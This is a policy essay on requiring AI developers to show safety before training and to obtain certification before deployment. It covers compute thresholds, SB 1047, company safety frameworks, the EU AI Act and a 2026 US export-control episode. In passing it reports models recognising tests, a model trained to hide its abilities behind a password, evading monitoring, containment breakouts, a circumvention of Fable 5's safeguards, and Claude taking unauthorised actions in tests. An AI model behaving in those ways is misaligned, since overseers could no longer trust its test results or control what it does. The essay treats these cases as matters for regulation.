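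The analogy's greatest weakness is that AI has no settled test. A randomised trial can show whether a drug works even if nobody understands why. People can still dispute the results, and a statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that no trial he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards. But companies and regulators broadly agree on what a good trial looks like, while they have no such agreement on how to show that an AI model will not misuse its abilities, especially if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

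In 1938, Congress required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" and allowed officials to suspend a drug if new methods later showed it to be unsafe. An AI law could use a similar formula, so that the evidence required would improve with the science. But in 1937 a few animal experiments would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous, and the law didn't require them. For some of the most serious dangers from AI, a regulator could require every test now available and still not know whether the model was safe.

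## Requiring a safety showing before training

Before training starts, there is no model to test, so a developer that must show the finished model will be safe to release has almost no direct evidence. It has much more if it only has to show that the training run will be acceptably safe, because it already controls the computers and can try out its procedures on earlier models.

### What a developer can show in advance

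| Subject | Evidence available before training | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Forecasts from smaller runs | Abilities that do not follow the trend |
| Security of the weights | Audits and simulated attacks | Whether the best attackers could get in |
| Containment | Attempts by existing models to break out | Whether a more capable model could find another way out |
| Testing | A plan with dates and passing marks | Whether the tests will detect the real dangers |
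| Stopping | Written conditions and rehearsed shutdowns | Whether managers will keep to them under pressure |
| Responsibility | A named person with the power to stop the run | How that person will use it |

Evidence about containment has to be fairly general, because a developer cannot list every attack a more capable model might discover. The developer can show that the training environment has no route to the internet and that a single break-in would not expose other systems. It can also measure how quickly it can react. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company runs frontier training without live internet access and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

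It helps to write down the tests and stopping conditions early, because a company that has already spent a billion dollars on a run will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

Forecasts are the only item on the list that concerns the future model itself. Developers usually forecast its *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging the results. Suppose three small runs, each using ten times as much computation as the last, end with losses of 2.20, 2.00 and 1.84. If the loss can never fall below 1.20, the gaps above that floor are 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64, so each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the gap. Another tenfold increase should leave a gap of about 0.51, for a loss of about 1.71.

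This method can be very accurate. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But a regulator wants to know whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and can't determine that from the loss.

### Proposals from before 2026

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would require a "Training Authorization" for any model above a large compute threshold. The process has four steps:

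1. The company applies, giving details of the model, a training timeline and estimates of how its capabilities will progress.
2. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place, and then authorises the run.
3. While the regulator monitors training, it specifies what the model must satisfy before deployment, and the company plans an experiment for each requirement.
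4. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.

At the second step, the regulator does not have to decide whether the finished model will be safe. It can also check the company's capability estimates later. If a half-trained model is already much more capable than the company predicted for the finished one, the company understands its own training less well than it thought.

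Another early design, intended to prevent accidents during training, has two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, government or international inspectors must supervise the run. They test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's computation, and may pause training if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The company can appeal. Above the higher threshold, training is forbidden by default. To get an exception, a company must convince a supermajority of an international expert board, and every participating government must agree.

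Both thresholds rise slightly every day so that a pause does not end with a sudden jump in capabilities. The board can lower them quickly if someone discovers a more efficient way to train models. Below the lower threshold, evaluation can wait until after training, as long as the model's outputs do not reach people or vulnerable computer systems before then.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI development, proposed a simpler scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Applicants would submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Data centres capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a separate licence and would have to know who their customers were. A data centre at that threshold would take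 over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the second licence would cover many facilities too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

The regulator could also revoke licences, delete systems and seek criminal charges if a developer broke certain prohibitions. One of these bars AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, it would now ban much of the ordinary work at leading AI companies, which use their models to write code and run experiments.

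California came closest to putting duties before training into law. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut it down completely and promptly
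- write a safety and security protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance
- make senior staff responsible for following the protocol
- publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's attorney general

The bill did not fully require a safety showing before training, because nobody had to approve the developer's protocol. A developer with weak evidence could have started training anyway and faced legal consequences later. Developers had to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or similar harm only before releasing it or using it for something other than training and evaluation.

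The version introduced in February 2024 relied much more on forecasts. A developer could avoid most of the duties if it determined before training that the model would have no hazardous capability, and certified this under penalty of perjury. Signing would have been risky, because nobody could predict capabilities well.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. The second objection leaves out the risks of theft and accidents during training.

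### OpenAI's guidelines for its own runs

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company was first using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI was requiring a safety showing before training, although it was judging the evidence itself.

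OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* turned this into a general rule on 28 September. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The documentation covers three subjects:

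- **Alignment during training:** Staff and automated systems review the data and look for flawed tasks that would reward a model for cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment:** Several layers of security surround the run, and testers keep trying to break them. The company keeps records of what models do in a form that nobody can alter.
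- **Monitoring:** If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone who did not write the documentation then writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Finally, senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each has a veto. The executive in charge of the run answers for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

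This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to train. The separate vetoes should also catch more mistakes than a majority vote. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because all three work for the same company and read the same documents.

Written dissent works only if employees can disagree safely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them differ. Whatever the reasons, a critic whose job depends on the company is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, and the guidelines give no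 outside body a veto.

The procedure also requires a lot of computation. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, though this varied widely between tasks. This still slows research much less than a ban would.

### Thresholds based on capability

In its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI already promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In cybersecurity, a model could reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. The policy is weaker than the word "halt" suggests, because specifying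 a safeguard is much easier than showing that it works.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

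OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In the earlier example, the smallest run has a perplexity of 9.0, and the forecast for the largest is 5.5.

Perplexity suits a rule that applies before training because developers can predict it better than almost anything else about a model. They can also measure it at any point in pretraining. But it is a poor measure of danger. RL can make a model far better at carrying out tasks, including cyberattacks, without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also does not measure whether people can monitor a model, which is supposed to determine where the first threshold goes. Two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how faithfully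 their chain of thought reflects what they are doing.

The proposal does not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the threshold without permission. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh for a proposal at most two days old, but the threshold cannot stop a training run until it is set at a specific number.

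OpenAI has been firmer about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build successive generations of more capable AI without human direction. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for the company that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version unless it can be done safely. OpenAI accepts the strong reading of the precautionary principle for this one activity. Lehane also called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

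### Amodei's five principles

On the same day that Altman and Brockman published their outline, Anthropic's chief executive published a rival one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people train, test and guard a model, and rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. If so, the probability of catastrophe in a cost-benefit calculation depends partly on the developer, and requiring developers to show safety can reduce that probability as well as measure it.

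He proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

1. **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents and share sensitive information with evaluators or regulators.
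2. **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
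4. **Speed limits:** The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
5. **Pacing:** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The first two principles together would let a government stop a training run before it began, but Amodei does not propose that companies wait for approval. As Stanton describes it, a company assesses the risk, and the government may step in if it finds the risk unacceptable. Work goes ahead unless officials object, as with human drug trials in the United States, so inconclusive evidence would not stop a training run.

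The schemes differ most in what happens when nobody can tell whether a run is safe enough:

| Scheme | When it applies | Who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Before a run above a compute threshold | Regulator | The run does not start |
| Two thresholds, between them | During the run | Inspectors | The run continues |
| Two thresholds, above both | Before the run | Expert board and governments | The run does not start |
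| ControlAI | Before a run above 10²⁵ operations | Regulator | The run does not start |
| SB 1047 | Before a run above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developer | The developer may start |
| OpenAI's guidelines | Before an RL run starts or continues | Senior staff | Any reviewer may stop it |
| Amodei's principles | When training or internal deployment begins | Government | The run goes ahead |

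Amodei's version has an advantage when the regulator is new and understaffed, because the regulator's delays do not hold up every company. But an overworked regulator will also let dangerous runs through, as American officials could with drugs under the 1938 law. The embedded evaluators would help, because they would already know the company when its assessment arrived.

To address the worry about careless rivals, he would also combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres and stronger protection for weights and research secrets. The export controls, access limits and security measures might allow time for checks, but they would do nothing about a careless company at home, so he wants the domestic rules to bind every frontier developer. Neither his outline nor OpenAI's is law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have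 promised legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto it.

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in September 2023, shows how hard it is for one company to keep a promise to pause training. The first version set safety levels for increasingly dangerous models. It put the burden of proof on Anthropic by requiring the company to pause training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind.

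The second version, in October 2024, made the condition more specific. If a model still in pretraining became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would stop training until it had put that security in place. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes another condition from the version in force in 2025. Once models could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to develop "an affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

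In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to stop regardless of what others did. Anthropic would now delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. This argument, another case of the careless-rival problem, has some force, but the condition is easy to escape. The leading companies are so close that any of them can honestly doubt it is ahead, and then none has to wait.

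Later versions followed quickly, reaching 3.4 in July. In August, Anthropic still argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. It then disclosed that it had paused some higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). It used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolation of models.

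EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic now plans a separate policy on how quickly development should proceed. The six-week pretraining delay it announced in November went beyond what the February condition seemed to require. Anthropic has therefore become more willing in practice to delay training, even though its written commitment to do so has weakened. Later management could stop delaying training without breaking the policy, which is a good argument for putting the condition in law.

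Other companies' policies have had similar clauses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting both development and deployment in the three policies it compared. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had one risk threshold for deployment and a higher one for further training, so the company could keep studying a model that was too dangerous to deploy. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed this arrangement.

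### Whether anyone can forecast capabilities

The most serious objection to requiring a safety showing before training is that developers cannot predict the capabilities that matter. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions where guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32%, but by 2024 the best models scored 90%, about the same as human experts in each subject. The early scores gave almost no basis for predicting that rise. Trends can also reverse. On one test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or by its outcome, larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

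The objection defeats any rule that requires an accurate forecast, since no developer could comply, but it has less force against a rule that requires developers to prepare for their forecasts being wrong. A regulator could apply a safety factor, as toxicologists do, by asking the developer to prepare for the model it would expect from ten times the planned computation. If the developer can secure and contain a model that capable, it is tolerable for the actual model to be moderately more capable than forecast. The margin does not guarantee protection against a completely new ability, and there is no principled way to choose its size.

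Poor forecasting doesn't justify letting training go ahead unchecked either. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If he is right, a regulator that demanded strong evidence of alignment would often have to refuse to let labs train the next generation of models. One that demanded only good security and containment would refuse much less often, but it would be relying on those measures to hold against a model whose goals nobody had verified.

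### Whether computation measures danger

A compute threshold is practical because the developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, and outsiders can check this against its hardware and electricity use. But the relationship between compute and danger changes over time. *Certified Safe* reports that the computation used for training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, and that algorithms had improved about as quickly. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of four each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below ControlAI's threshold.

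SB 1047's cost condition would have made this worse. Once 10²⁶ operations cost less than $100 million, the bill would no longer have covered a model trained with that much computation, even if it was just as dangerous.

Some developers account for better algorithms by using *effective computation*, the amount of computation that older methods would have needed to produce the same result. It is a better guide to capability than raw computation, but developers have to estimate it, so it loses some of the simplicity that made raw computation an attractive measure.

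A company can also build on earlier work. Suppose it starts from a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, adds training data written by another model that took 3 × 10²⁵, and uses 2 × 10²⁵ for RL. A rule that covers only the new run would count 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The two-threshold design counts everything that went into the model, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. It also adjusts for numerical precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts about half as much as a 32-bit one.

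Full accounting would be very difficult today. The rule exempts data that demonstrably existed before September 2021, when little online text came from AI. A developer that uses newer text would have to trace which models wrote it and how much computation each had used. A regulator could instead count only the computation that went into the base model and any data the developer deliberately generated, which would close the largest loophole with far less work.

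A compute threshold can still serve as a first filter. It can identify which developers must supply evidence, and regulators can then use that evidence to decide whether they may train. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer loses some time on paperwork. Dangerous models below the threshold are a greater problem, so a law also needs a trigger based on capability. For example, it could require developers to report any model that matches the test scores of one already covered, however little compute it used.

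### When training begins

A rule that applies "before training" has to specify when training starts, and companies often keep adding training to a model for months. OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning (RL) runs. This makes sense if the main worry is a model acting through tools, but by then pretraining is over and the weights have been worth stealing for some time. A rule that applied only before pretraining would not cover later RL, so a company could do a modest amount of pretraining and then transform the model with RL.

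The law can avoid looking for a single start by attaching conditions to the events that change the danger:

- Before pretraining, the developer shows that its security is adequate and submits its forecasts, test plan and stopping conditions.
- At fixed amounts of computation, it compares the model's abilities with the forecasts.
- Before RL with tools, it shows that its containment and monitoring work.
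- Before a large new round of training on an existing model, it updates the evidence.

Each condition requires only evidence available by that point. At the start, the developer only has to show that it can run the next stage safely and stop when it ends, so it does not have to predict how all of training will go.

### How far apart the checks should be

Suppose a training run without safety checks has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risk rises as the model improves: 0.1% in the first quarter of training, 0.4% in the second, 1.5% in the third and 3% in the last. A single review before training that prevents one in five of these catastrophes would lower the total risk to 4%. Checks before each of the last three quarters that prevent four in five catastrophes in the following quarter would lower it to about 1.1%. The later checks work better because they test a real model shortly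 before the most dangerous stage.

These figures hold only if the danger is visible at the check before it. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the company's original policy, OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective computation doubled. Anthropic's first policy required tests at every fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred the shorter interval, citing evidence that in-context learning (picking up a new task from examples in the prompt) had emerged fully over a fivefold increase. A fivefold increase would include at least two of OpenAI's checks but might include only one of Anthropic's. Each doubling uses as much computation as everything before it, so up to half of a run could follow OpenAI's last check, and up to three quarters could follow Anthropic's. Checks at fixed steps late in the run, such as every 10%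 of the planned total, would leave smaller gaps.

A regulator that tested a model only after pretraining would underestimate what it could do after a short round of reinforcement learning. At that stage, a model may contain a great deal of information about viruses but be unable to carry out a long task. OpenAI's original tests therefore included extra training to bring out dangerous abilities. They also measured the model with and without its safeguards.

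Companies would object that stopping for each check leaves expensive chips idle. They could usually avoid the idle time by saving a copy of the model and testing it while training continued, provided the run would stop if the results were not accepted by a set date. That is reasonable early in pretraining, when the model has no tools and little ability to use them. Before reinforcement learning with tools, the run should wait for the results, because the next stage could cause the harm that the tests are meant to detect.

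## Certifying a model after training

Once training ends, a regulator can examine the model itself instead of a forecast. Certification makes the model's use and release depend on what the regulator finds. None of the main European or American laws on frontier AI requires certification yet, although the US government came close to requiring it in practice in the summer of 2026.

### From requirements to a certificate

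*Certified Safe*, the proposal modelled on aircraft certification, describes these later stages in detail. They start from the *certification basis*, the list of requirements that the regulator draws up during training, and from the developer's plan of experiments for each requirement.

Aviation requirements are specific. A twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the runway, and its emergency lights must last at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs must also meet "special conditions"; the Airbus A380 had 32. An AI regulator could add conditions in the same way. If tests during training suggest that a model will be able to browse the web by itself, the regulator might require it to obey robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated visitors should not access.

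Suppose a developer wants to offer its model to the public through a website, and one requirement is that it not substantially help untrained people make a pathogen. The developer could give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, ask both to plan harmless stand-in experiments, and compare their success. The test plan should set the largest acceptable difference before anyone sees the results. The testers should also use every technique that real users will have for drawing out dangerous abilities. If customers will be able to retrain the model, the testers have to retrain it too.

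The developer runs the experiments and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. For a broad requirement, this argument is a safety case. Officials then check the evidence, with full access to the model's weights. They observe some experiments, repeat a sample that they keep secret from the developer, and run their own private tests. Finally, a board of officials and independent experts considers all the evidence together, since safeguards that work separately may fail in combination.

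If the evidence is insufficient, the developer can run more tests, retrain the model or propose a narrower use. Retraining requires repeating a large sample of the earlier tests, so the developer may prefer to restrict use to, for instance, vetted companies.

The certificate includes a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. It can also require outside monitoring, specific security measures and an emergency shutdown procedure. After release, the regulator and the developer keep testing the model with the latest techniques and record incidents and near misses, and the developer allows inspections. The regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

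Developers often retrain a released model to fix a flaw. *Certified Safe* proposes that they notify the regulator but generally keep the model running while officials repeat some of the tests. This avoids penalising a company for making repairs, but small changes can add up, as they did with the 737 MAX. The regulator should therefore compare each version with the one it certified, not just with the previous version.

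The hardest part of certification is writing a complete list of requirements. Regulators may assume that future accidents will be no worse than past ones, and developers' standard tests become too easy within a few years. *Certified Safe* suggests that early lists rely more on general principles and become more specific as regulators gain experience. General principles cover more unforeseen dangers but leave more room for argument about whether a model has passed.

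### What current laws require

Certification keeps a model off the market when the evidence of its safety is missing or inconclusive. Several similar measures are weaker because they do not. Under a *disclosure* rule, the developer publishes its safety policies or test results. Under a *notification* rule, it informs an authority but does not have to wait for an answer. With *voluntary testing*, the developer chooses whether to let outsiders test the model and can ignore what they find. With a *mandatory audit*, the developer cannot refuse the audit but may still be free to release the model after a bad report.

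| Law or code | Main duties | Outside check | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission about the largest models; assess and reduce serious risks | The Commission can evaluate a model | No |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model, normally by release | Independent evaluation in most cases | No |
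| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | None required | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar transparency duties | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU can therefore withdraw a model, as it could under a certification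 system, but it doesn't require the approval that would normally come first.

The EU AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before companies sell AI for certain high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Companies usually carry out this assessment themselves, and it covers a particular application, not the general-purpose model behind it.

Developers can follow the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. A certifier would apply a similar standard, but under the code the developer judges its own evidence. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act.

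California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. Published frameworks let outsiders notice when a company breaks its promises. But SB 53 does not stop a company from releasing a model after honestly reporting that its tests were inconclusive.

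Illinois goes further and will require developers to let in independent auditors. But these are annual audits of the company, and they do not hold up individual releases. A model released the day after one audit could be in use for almost a year before the next, by which time its successor may have replaced it.

China comes closer to requiring approval. Companies must complete a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, and in practice they need the regulator to accept their application. However, the assessment has focused more on the services' output, including political content, than on catastrophic risks.

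### The American framework of 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It instructed several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers would give the government access to these models before release.

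According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the government can have up to 30 days' access to a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order expressly did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An article in Just Security, an online legal journal, argued that the order could not lawfully have authorised such a requirement without authority from Congress.

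On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a power it already had. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*.

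Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, although the directive did not order a general shutdown (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Anthropic, the government issued the directive because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The government lifted the controls by 1 July, after which Fable 5 returned gradually and American organisations could use Mythos 5.

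OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concluded in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank on the right, had already called the order an involuntary system of preapproval. In *The Many Open Questions*, for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the framework was still secret in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

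"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose access to its customers. It is harder to say how the framework has worked since then, because the administration has not published its terms.

This arrangement lacked most of what makes certification useful as a safety check. Anthropic had no published requirements to meet before launch, and outsiders cannot tell what evidence persuaded the government to lift the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the administration's long feud with Anthropic was part of the motive. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but worries that a president with secret standards could favour companies that please him, or give one political party early access to a model before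 an election. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

The episode showed that a government can quickly withdraw a hosted model, but that the available tools are crude. A certificate with a suspension procedure could have let officials restrict the risky uses while other customers kept their access.

### Proposals for mandatory checks

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the US Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information on request. Anyone who released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill makes release depend on taking part in the programme, not on passing the tests. The department would use the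 results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy dangerous AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to models that a company uses only internally.

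*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American policy outline from November 2026 that names no author or issuing body, follows the approach used for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, much as bank examiners work inside large banks, and review safeguards while models were being built.

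This outline would fill two major gaps by providing agreed requirements and inside access. For military AI, it requires independent testing before deployment. For civilian models, it doesn't specify whether an examiner who finds the safeguards inadequate could stop a release. Without that power, the examinations would not amount to certification, though they would still provide excellent information.

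Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might gain the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the government has to request proof before it can block a model, the release goes ahead when officials do nothing. The same is true of Amodei's proposed power to block models.

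Some proposals cover only one part of certification. Senator Maria Cantwell wants mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu focuses on withdrawal and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

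Britain has expert testers but no law for them to enforce. The AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation, which does not guarantee that it can see a model before release or that a company will act on its findings. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and risks
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
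3. no independent verification of safety claims
4. too little control over internal deployment, training and containment
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. too few safeguards for irreversible release
9. inadequate liability and redress for harm
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

Certification would directly address gaps 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, since each corresponds to a step in the process, but certification at release does not solve gaps 4 and 8. The committee does not think any single approach is sufficient, and it also recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

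### Models that work inside the company before release

A company may use a model for months before releasing it to the public. During that time, the model may write the company's code, run experiments and help build its successor. If the law requires a certificate only for release, nobody outside the company has to approve any of this, and a model that is never released needs no certificate.

The simplest answer is to require a separate certificate for internal deployment. *Certified Safe* treats use by trusted employees as one of several settings, each with its own requirements. For internal use, the requirements might cover theft, sabotage and whether the model can evade monitoring, but leave out tests of how the model behaves with members of the public. The company could then start using the model before gathering all the evidence needed for general release.

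Such a law would have to distinguish internal deployment from testing, because the company needs to run the model to gather evidence for the certificate. One workable boundary would be what the model can access. Employees could test the model freely in an isolated environment, but would need approval before letting it change the company's real code, reach the company's internal systems or help develop the next model.

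Current law mostly requires developers to provide information. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state can learn about a danger this way, but developers do not have to wait for its permission.

Enforcement is harder when a company uses a model internally than when it releases one publicly, because customers and journalists cannot see internal use. *Certified Safe* rates secret deployment among the most serious problems for its scheme. A company could copy a model as soon as supervised training ended and use the copy. It could also submit one model for testing and use another, or train a model to hide its abilities unless someone supplies a password.

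Volkswagen did something similar in about 11 million vehicles, using software that recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. The company gave regulators false explanations until August 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told the regulators the truth.

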